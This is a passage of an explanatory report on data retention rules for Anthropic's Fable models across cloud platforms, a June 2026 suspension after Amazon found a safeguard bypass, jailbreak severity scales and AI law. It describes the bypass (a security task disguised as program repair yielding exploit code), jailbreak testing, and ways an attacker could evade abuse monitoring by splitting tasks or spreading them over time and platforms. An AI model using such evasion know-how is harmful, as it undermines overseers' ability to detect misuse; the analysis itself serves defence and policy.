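### Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry

The table compares how three platforms handle data from Fable models under the standard rules, as of November. The entries for review on Foundry follow from Anthropic's general rules and its role as operator.

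| | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud, run by Google | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the data | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Location | The region that processed the request | The region or group of regions the customer chose | Customers can limit processing to the United States |
| Automated review | AWS | Google and the model's developer | Anthropic |
| Human review of flagged data | AWS staff | Google staff | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
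| How a customer opts in | A retention setting for an account or project | Consent to a safety addendum, once per project | A separate Azure subscription, if the current one has zero retention |

On Bedrock, the retained copy stays wherever AWS processed the request, so a German bank's loan files could be stored on another continent for up to 30 days. Google Cloud keeps its logs in the region the customer selected, but customers cannot encrypt them with their own keys.

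Microsoft says that on Foundry, Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, while inference takes place in Azure. *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a question on Microsoft's help forum, cites Microsoft documentation that places Claude on "Anthropic-managed infrastructure". Both statements could be true if Anthropic manages machines inside Azure. For a customer's privacy review, it matters more that Anthropic handles the prompts.

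Google's arrangement is less clear. Its customers must agree to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. In August, Google Cloud listed only itself as running automated tools on the logs, but by November it had added model providers. Anthropic's software may therefore analyse the logs within Google's cloud, without copying them.

The companies also describe the 30-day period differently. Anthropic requires the data to be kept for at least 30 days, whereas AWS and Google keep it for up to 30 days. Read literally, both rules are met only if the data is kept for exactly 30 days.

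### How Bedrock's settings changed

When Fable 5 launched, Bedrock customers could use it only if they chose a setting called `provider_data_share`. AWS warned that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The June version of AWS's *Data retention* also said that AWS shared prompts and answers with Anthropic. But Anthropic told the same customers that retained data "stays in AWS".

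Securosis, a security research firm, suggested how both could be right. The data might stay in AWS's storage, where Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers read it. It would then cross an access boundary without moving to another company's servers.

It is also possible that AWS never used the permission the setting gave it. By late November, AWS was calling `provider_data_share` a "legacy" setting and said that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". The word "today" means the statement doesn't cover what happened over the summer. A bank that turned the setting on in June should ask AWS in writing whether Anthropic received or read any of its prompts.

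By the launch of Fable 5.1 on September 1, AWS had introduced a setting called `aws_review`. With this setting, AWS keeps the data inside its own boundary, its own staff may review it, and Anthropic does not receive it. Fable 5.2 has the same requirement. The latest version of AWS's *Data retention* ranks the settings from least to most permissive:

`none` < `default` < `aws_review` < `provider_data_share`

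A model works only if the customer's setting is at least as permissive as the model requires. For the Fable models, the minimum is `aws_review`, so customers who had already chosen `provider_data_share` did not have to change anything.

Bedrock uses the project's setting if it has one, and otherwise the account's setting. The company behind the clerk's assistant could set its account to `none` and put the assistant in a project set to `aws_review`. If the assistant also sent requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in that project, AWS would not retain them, because Opus 4.8 permits zero retention. But projects work on only one of Bedrock's two endpoints (the addresses that receive requests). On the other, the company would have to change the setting for its whole account in that region.

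The launch caught some security teams unprepared. A single command could change the data retention setting for an entire account, and AWS had given no advance notice of the option. A programmer trying Fable 5 could have changed a bank's setting before its security team knew this was possible. Chris Farris of Securosis found that AWS's activity logs listed one version of the command under a different heading from other Bedrock actions, so existing monitoring tools could miss it. A company can block the change with an organisation-wide policy, but according to Farris, AWS had not published instructions for doing so when it announced the model.

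### Customers' objections

Some customers said they could not accept the new terms. InfoQ quotes a German user who called them a "deal breaker" and expected many other European companies to agree. Another user worked with health data, which US law generally allows a supplier to handle only under a special contract. The user's company had one with AWS and wanted to know whether it would need another with Anthropic.

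Farris argued that Anthropic had become a subprocessor, a supplier that handles personal data for another supplier. Customers would have to update their contracts and their records of who handles personal data. He also warned that American authorities could demand the data under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. AWS, also an American company, could already receive such demands, but under zero retention it would have had no stored prompts to hand over.

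The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data rather than trade secrets, and it does not ban all storage for 30 days. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* is therefore too broad in stating that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. A bank would still need a lawful reason to let another company keep its borrowers' files, and it might have promised those borrowers that no such copy would exist.

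Microsoft reportedly had doubts as well, and limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rules. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* cites a June 10 Reuters report, which in turn cited The Verge. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* says the company worried that staff would enter confidential information. The accounts seem to rest on The Verge's article, so they do not independently confirm one another.

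The Free Press Journal noted that Microsoft was selling the same model through GitHub Copilot and Foundry at the time. The two decisions are compatible, since a bank's lawyers might accept terms that Microsoft's lawyers would not accept for Microsoft's source code. But the restriction must have made it harder to persuade customers to accept the terms.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic called its data retention rule essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, but wrote that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. On August 19, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention. Anthropic softened its rule about two weeks later. Competition probably influenced the timing, but Anthropic had designed the replacement with more than 100 customers and must have started that work before OpenAI's announcement.

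### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), lets a business store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, control the encryption keys and decide who can open the files. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords or API keys. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, alerts go directly to the business, and no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

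Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. A bank could, for example, hold the keys but still let Anthropic's reviewers examine alerts. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider charges for storing and moving the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out to security teams at regulated firms that they also have to pay for staff to investigate alerts.

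A customer's own reviewers may be better placed than Anthropic's to judge an alert. If an alert shows a bank employee asking how to get past the bank's login page, the bank can check whether she belongs to its red team. The bank may also be able to show her manager a confidential file that an outsider has no right to read.

Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers temporary zero retention for Fable models. The offer covers their internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. The usage policy still applies, and classifiers still check requests as they arrive. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June rule still applied to subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

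A bank's eligibility for zero retention does not automatically cover the clerk's assistant, which another company sells to many banks. Anthropic says certain products built on Claude may extend zero retention to their eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The bank would have to ask the integrator whether the assistant is one of these products.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the temporary arrangement gives eligible Bedrock customers zero retention for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 through December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will again keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. If customer-owned storage is not ready by then, a bank that cannot accept AWS's copy will have to stop using the models or negotiate an extension.

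### OpenAI's approach

AWS keeps all traffic for Fable models, but for most OpenAI models on the same platform it keeps only requests and answers that a classifier has flagged. Software examines the flagged traffic for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing.

Amazon promises that no one can access Daybreak customers' prompts. It could still store flagged requests without breaking that promise, as long as only software can read them. Customers do not have to share data with OpenAI to use GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.

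Google Cloud monitors customers who use Astra more strictly. Google logs all prompts and answers for Astra, Claude Fable, and OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna models. In August it listed only Claude models under these rules. Projects are exempt if the developer approves them for zero retention, but Google does not guarantee approval. The same request to the same model could therefore be logged on Google Cloud but not on Bedrock.

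In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its existing checks under zero retention examined each interaction separately. For its own service, it proposed Private Safety Processing, a system that would look for patterns across related interactions while the content stayed on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

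When the system detects a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity but not the text. It can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets a fuller alert and can send OpenAI evidence if it wants to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August and planned to begin a wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web noted that until the paper appeared, outsiders could not check the claim that OpenAI's staff would never see the content. They would need to know where the decrypted text exists while the software reads it, and whether OpenAI could change the software to send back more than a category and a severity.

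"Zero data retention" used to mean that no copy survived the request. Under both companies' plans, with EFS and Private Safety Processing, the term also covers a copy that survives for weeks, as long as the developer's staff cannot read it. This arrangement is probably enough for a bank whose main worry is disclosure to Anthropic or OpenAI, but not for a law firm that has promised to keep no copy anywhere.

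### What each design can detect

Storing only flagged traffic works well if each request gives at least a faint sign of danger. Suppose a classifier flags 2% of an attacker's requests. An attacker who sends 500 variations of a prompt would leave about ten of them on file, enough to suggest a pattern. An attacker who splits a task into five questions would have a

0.98^5 ≈ 90%

chance of leaving nothing on file. AWS would have a better chance of catching the second attacker if he used Fable 5, because it would have all five questions.

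Even a complete record covers only 30 days. If an attacker spread 500 attempts evenly over a year, any 30-day period would contain about

500 × (30 / 365) ≈ 41

of them. The overall chance of success would still be 92%, but the pattern would be much fainter. The monitoring system could keep a small summary of suspicious activity for longer than the text itself, although customers would reasonably want to know what was in it.

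An attacker could also divide the work among platforms. AWS can compare requests within Bedrock but can't see those on Google Cloud, and since September Anthropic has not received Bedrock's data. Before Fable 5.1, Anthropic might have been able to compare traffic across platforms, if it had the access that AWS described in June. Keeping the data inside each cloud protects customers' privacy but prevents this comparison. Customer-owned storage could divide the evidence further, unless Anthropic's software can compare alerts from different companies.

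Google has a method that could find repeated prompts without a person reading them. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer cyber restrictions, it keeps logs in the customer's environment and creates anonymised "shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping pieces of text. A prompt of 40 words contains 38 sequences of three consecutive words. If an attacker replaces one word in the middle, three sequences change and 35 stay the same. The two versions then have 41 different sequences between them, so their similarity is

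35 / 41 ≈ 85%.

This is a good way to find slight variations of one request. It would do little against split tasks, because a question about a software flaw and one about remote access may share no sequence.

Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose ten of 100,000 accounts belong to attackers, and the software flags nine of those ten but also one in every thousand innocent accounts. It would flag about 100 innocent accounts, so only

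9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

of the alerts would be correct. Someone has to separate the nine from the hundred, preferably before the developer closes any accounts. An AWS reviewer can read the suspicious conversation. OpenAI, with only a category and a severity, would depend on the customer to explain it.

EFS relies on the customer even more, because it sends the alerts to the customer's own staff. This is sensible if a thief has stolen a bank's API key or a bank employee is misusing Claude, since the bank wants to stop the misuse. It would fail if the customer were the attacker, because a fraudulent company could ignore every alert and might try to delete or alter the stored data. Anthropic lowers this risk by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, but EFS would be safer if Anthropic also received a minimal signal when a serious alert went unanswered. OpenAI's design already comes close to this,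 because OpenAI learns the category and severity and can act on its own.

Neither company included a measured detection rate in its announcement. An outside tester could provide one by planting attacks, including repeated prompts, split tasks and slow campaigns, in ordinary traffic and counting how many each system caught. The tester could use invented loan files so that no bank would have to reveal real customer data. If a system that stored only flagged traffic caught nearly as many attacks as one that stored everything, Anthropic would have little reason to demand the full record.

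## Withdrawing and restoring a model: Claude Fable 5

Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026. Amazon told Anthropic and then the US government. By the end of that week, no customer could use Fable 5 on any platform, and the model remained unavailable for almost three weeks.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart for Project Glasswing partners. Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft began selling Fable 5 that day, and GitHub started adding it to Copilot. According to a source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Anthropic had notified government officials of the release several times and they had not objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government, the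 UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

### Amazon's report

The researchers presented a security task to Fable 5 as ordinary repair work on a program. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

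On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos, and Jassy did so that day. Herrera and Nolan (2026) give this account in *The week that changed AI*, having spoken to two people familiar with Amazon.

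Other reports make the warning sound less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called that evening or the next morning. Those companies may have had their own evidence or been repeating what they had heard from Amazon.

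Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Anthropic had committed to spend $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. Amazon also sold Fable 5 through Bedrock, and as a Glasswing partner it already knew what a Mythos model could do.

IBTimes UK points out that Amazon and Anthropic compete for the same business customers. But a shutdown would cost Amazon sales and could reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic, so it is hard to see what Amazon stood to gain. Jassy also told Bessent that other developers' models worried him, which suggests he was not trying to single out Anthropic, though that detail comes from Amazon's side. Perhaps Amazon, which runs computers for banks and governments, did not want attackers to learn the technique. Publicly,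 Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

### The order of June 12

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, the United States also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person works in California.

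On Friday, June 12, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to Axios's source at the company. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed government approval before it could offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

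Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic therefore cut off everyone, including the Americans whom the order still allowed it to serve.

Checking nationality would have been even harder on a cloud platform, since only the bank knows who its clerk is. Anthropic would have needed the bank, the integrator and AWS to pass along the clerk's nationality or enforce the rule themselves. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for users' nationality.

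Lutnick had written to Anthropic, which passed the instruction on. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, about four hours after the letter arrived, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking service, preserves the text. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

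Other Claude models kept working. Integrators whose code already switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refused a request were better prepared than most. However, a request for a withdrawn model would probably produce an error instead of a refusal, and the same code might not recognise the error.

Customers outside the United States could do little except wait or use another model. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown, Nolan reports. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Foreign members of Glasswing lost Mythos 5 but could presumably go back to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

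The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially when people only use a model through an API. An API customer receives the model's answers but not its weights, so the government would have had to argue that using the model from abroad amounts to exporting it. Bullock also raised a free speech concern, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected expression.

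The government's practical reply to the point about weights was that if a model can find serious flaws in software, a foreign intelligence service can benefit from its answers without holding a copy. This supports controlling dangerous answers, but the order also blocked ordinary uses, such as a clerk in London summarizing loan files.

### Each side's case

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials told Politico they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated.

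Anthropic complained about how little it had been told. It had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. According to Nolan, Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. That is compatible with Sacks's account, because a company that considers a bypass minor would probably decline to pull the model over it. The two sides disagree about what warning Anthropic received. An official told Axios that talks had gone on for hours early on Friday, while Anthropic's source said nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the 1 p.m. call.

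Anthropic's main technical argument was that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual. Anthropic tested less capable models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and many of them found the same flaws, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are good evidence about the particular flaws Amazon used, but weaker evidence about the bypass technique, which might also have worked on harder flaws that only a Mythos model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but it did not describe a test on harder flaws. The most useful experiment would be to try the technique on programs where Mythos 5 finds flaws and Opus 4.8 does not.

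Anthropic's account also changed a little. On June 12 it described a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30 it disclosed the exploit code as well, but still called the episode routine defensive work. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it wants Fable 5 to block. Although the exploit was apparently easy to write, a safeguard had failed to block something it was meant to stop.

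Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the report. She thought the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask, and that models have to answer them for defenders to keep up with attackers. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so it chose at least one of its own reviewers. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also described the bypass as minor at most, but acknowledged that Techzine knew few of the specifics.

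The order may have had as much to do with trust as with the bypass. Herrera and Nolan summarise a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Other reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

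Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but did not explain the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never mentioned this in their conversations. Good evidence that attackers were using the bypass would make the order much easier to defend, but officials have not published any.

### The new classifier

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the shutdown. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press reports suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. Anthropic had said much the same when it released Fable 5.

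Anthropic's eventual fix was a new classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

Such a classifier has to set a cutoff within a range of similar requests. Anthropic deliberately sets it so that the classifier also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak shifts the cutoff a little, the requests it lets through should come from this margin and not from the dangerous requests beyond it. Anthropic had already given Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model, and it says Amazon's bypass fell within that margin.

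A wider margin causes more false alarms, and Anthropic warned that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users soon complained about restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. Opus 4.8 could take over the blocked coding tasks, but customers could already use that model throughout the suspension.

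Researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the old and the new safeguards. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said the researchers had agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards too, the shutdown is harder to justify. But Anthropic's account would carry more weight if CAISI had published its results.

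*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports an outside test from July, in which the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

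That is a strong result for Fable 5, although some universal jailbreaks could have escaped the search. If 0.3% of the random attacks that FAR.AI could assemble were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing all of them would be

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 5%.

The test looked for universal bypasses. The bypass Anthropic describes would have been too narrow to count, so Fable 5 could have had the same perfect score before the repair.

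### An uneven return

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore it for a set of US organisations. Anthropic knew these organisations by name, and it would have been much harder to get approval for each of Fable 5's users. On June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

The government lifted the controls on both models that day. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards. It had given up some independence to restore Fable 5. Bove (2026) called the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s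 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

| Channel | Withdrawn | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, selected US organisations | June 12 | From June 26 |
| Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps and API | June 12 | July 1 |
| Fable 5, GitHub Copilot | June 12 | July 1 |
| Fable 5, Amazon Bedrock | June 12 | July 1, with some routes failing |
| Fable 5, Google Cloud | June 12 | Soon after July 1; no exact date found |
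| Fable 5, Microsoft Foundry | June 12 | Soon after July 1; no exact date found |

In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, AWS security chief Amy Herzog announced that Fable 5 would return to Bedrock the next day. She added that testers at Amazon, which had reported the fault, had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards.

An engineer at the Japanese technology company Classmethod tried the model on Bedrock on July 1, at 2:50 a.m. Washington time. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a request from Northern Virginia worked when AWS kept it within the United States, but all three attempts to use the worldwide route from the same region failed. A second type of Bedrock address returned a message that the model did not exist.

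An engineer's request from Tokyo failed because of its data retention setting. He could not find the cause, but he may have opted in only for Virginia, since Bedrock's retention settings can apply to one region at a time. A bank in Frankfurt that depended on the worldwide route might have waited longer for the model than one in New York, even though AWS already listed it as active in five regions.

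GitHub (2026) announced on July 1 that Fable 5 was available in Copilot again. On its developer forum, Google Cloud said only that the model would be "returning soon". The release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) have no entry from June 30 to August 15 for Fable 5's return, though they record the arrival of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. DeepLearning.AI's article says that access on AWS, Google Cloud and Foundry followed soon after Anthropic's own release.

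Withdrawing the model took one evening because each company only had to stop serving it. Restoring it on Bedrock involved several regions, routes and customer settings, each of which could fail separately. A bank that tests how its assistant copes with the sudden loss of a model should therefore also test the model's return, in the region the bank uses.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had argued about whether the bypass was serious, but they had no agreed way to measure severity. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that companies know which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar system because nobody will ever eliminate them.

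Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponization: how much work does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

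The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the risk, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

Suppose a researcher discovers an unusual prompt that gets Fable 5 to find a complicated flaw in software that banks use to settle payments. No other public model or tool can find the flaw. The prompt works only on this flaw, needs dozens of attempts, and took her months to develop. She reports it privately to Anthropic. A month later, someone posts a version of the prompt that works on the first try, and by the following year free models can find the flaw without a special prompt.

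| | Private report | Simpler version posted online | Free models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the highest score | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Full score | Not scored |
| Result | Initial level, which reviewers may raise | Higher total | CJS-0 |

Reviewers would have good reason to raise the first result, because the draft lists a critical new flaw in widely used software as one of the grounds for doing so. The last result means only that the jailbreak no longer gives attackers an advantage, and the banks would still have to patch the payment software.

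On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could produce the same findings. If officials believed that it gave attackers some of Mythos's abilities, they would score the capability gain above zero and go on to the other questions. The bypass would then be rated more serious for ease of use, since it apparently took no special skill. The draft shows that the two sides disagreed about the capability gain, but they would still have to agree on how to score it.

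The zero rule also makes Fable 5's rating depend on its competitors. FAR.AI needed about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If an attacker can cheaply get the same help from another company's model, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little risk, and the scale should reflect that. But two developers could then each cite the other's weak safeguards as a reason not to repair their own.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since published version 1.0 of a shared Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores jailbreaks from zero to three on each of much the same four questions, then gives a final rating from low to critical. A score of three for capability gain means the jailbroken model performs about as well as one with no safeguards.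 The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

A shared scale does not determine who receives a report or who decides the score. Amazon's finding reached the Treasury secretary because Jassy brought it up on a call about another subject. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommended that the government set up one place to receive jailbreak reports, assess their severity and match the response to it. It also recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet developers every month. With such a process, CAISI could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 and a few weaker models before Lutnick sent his letter. Anthropic could have kept selling the model during those tests, or limited it to low-risk uses if officials had evidence that attackers already knew the technique.

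## Legal duties along the chain

Andy Jassy told the White House about the Fable 5 bypass voluntarily, and US government review before release is also voluntary, at least on paper. Anthropic's contracts largely determine what integrators may do with Claude. The European Union, California and New York have made some of these arrangements legal duties. The EU's AI Act divides the duties among the companies in the chain, while the two state laws deal almost entirely with developers.

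### Placing a model on the European market

The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has one developed for it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even if the customer pays nothing.

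Under the EU AI Act, a company can place a model on the market through almost any channel. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, lists the European Commission's examples, which include an API, a cloud service, a public repository, a copy on the customer's own machines and a chatbot with the model inside. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can also place a model on the market by using it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

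Only the first supply counts, so the date depends on which channel opens first. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 through its own service on April 23, 2026, weeks before Bedrock offered it. If European customers could use the model that day, its later arrival on Bedrock did not set a new date.

A platform doesn't become a model's provider just by hosting it. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), a summary of the Commission's guidance, states that a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to another company's repository. By the same reasoning, Anthropic is probably the provider of Claude on Bedrock, even though AWS runs the model.

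If a developer explicitly excludes the EU, however, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. Suppose an American developer publishes a model's weights and bars their use in the EU, but a German software company puts the model into the bank clerk's assistant anyway. The German company would have to document a model it did not train and may know little about.

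Some duties begin long before release. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, meaning that it could seriously affect safety, security or society across the EU. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will be reached. The provider can't postpone this notice by staging the release, because the deadline depends on the amount of computation used in training.

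### What integrators must receive

The current text of *Article 53*, published by the European Commission, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that intend to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

The company behind the clerk's assistant depends mostly on the second duty, which requires the provider to give it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own legal obligations. According to the Commission's FAQ, this information includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider must offer it without being asked and keep it up to date.

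The integrator does not automatically get the test results. Article 53 requires the provider to include its evaluation results in the documentation that authorities can request. The provider may also protect trade secrets in what it gives integrators. It could therefore warn that a model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents without disclosing how often this happened in its tests. An integrator would want to know that rate before deciding whether the assistant may send emails.

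Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. They can lose the exemption by making money from the model, for example by giving away the weights but charging for hosted access through an API.

### Safety reports and limited previews

Providers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce those risks, test the model against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they place a model on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it provides an interim report.

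A limited preview triggers the report only if it places the model on the market. If any partner in the GPT-5.6 preview used the model in the EU, the report could have been due either when the preview began or at general availability, 13 days later.

Schnurr considers the question unsettled. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions". Companies can test high-risk systems (those the Act regulates most strictly) in real conditions under a separate procedure, which requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The Act has no such procedure for general-purpose models, so developers have to work out for themselves whether the exemption covers private previews and anonymous trials on Arena.

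He warns that counting every outside test as a market release would burden developers, while a generous exemption would weaken the law. Several companies, including Microsoft and Apple, supported his paper or gave input on it. They would benefit from more room for testing, but he presents both risks fairly.

A preview that customers use for their own work should probably count as placing the model on the market. If only general availability counted, Claude Mythos Preview would never have required a report, even though Glasswing's members were using it on their own software.

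Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone the model mainly to help develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Before or when it deploys a model, the developer must publish a report on its website covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part.

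New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law but gives developers less time to report safety incidents.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
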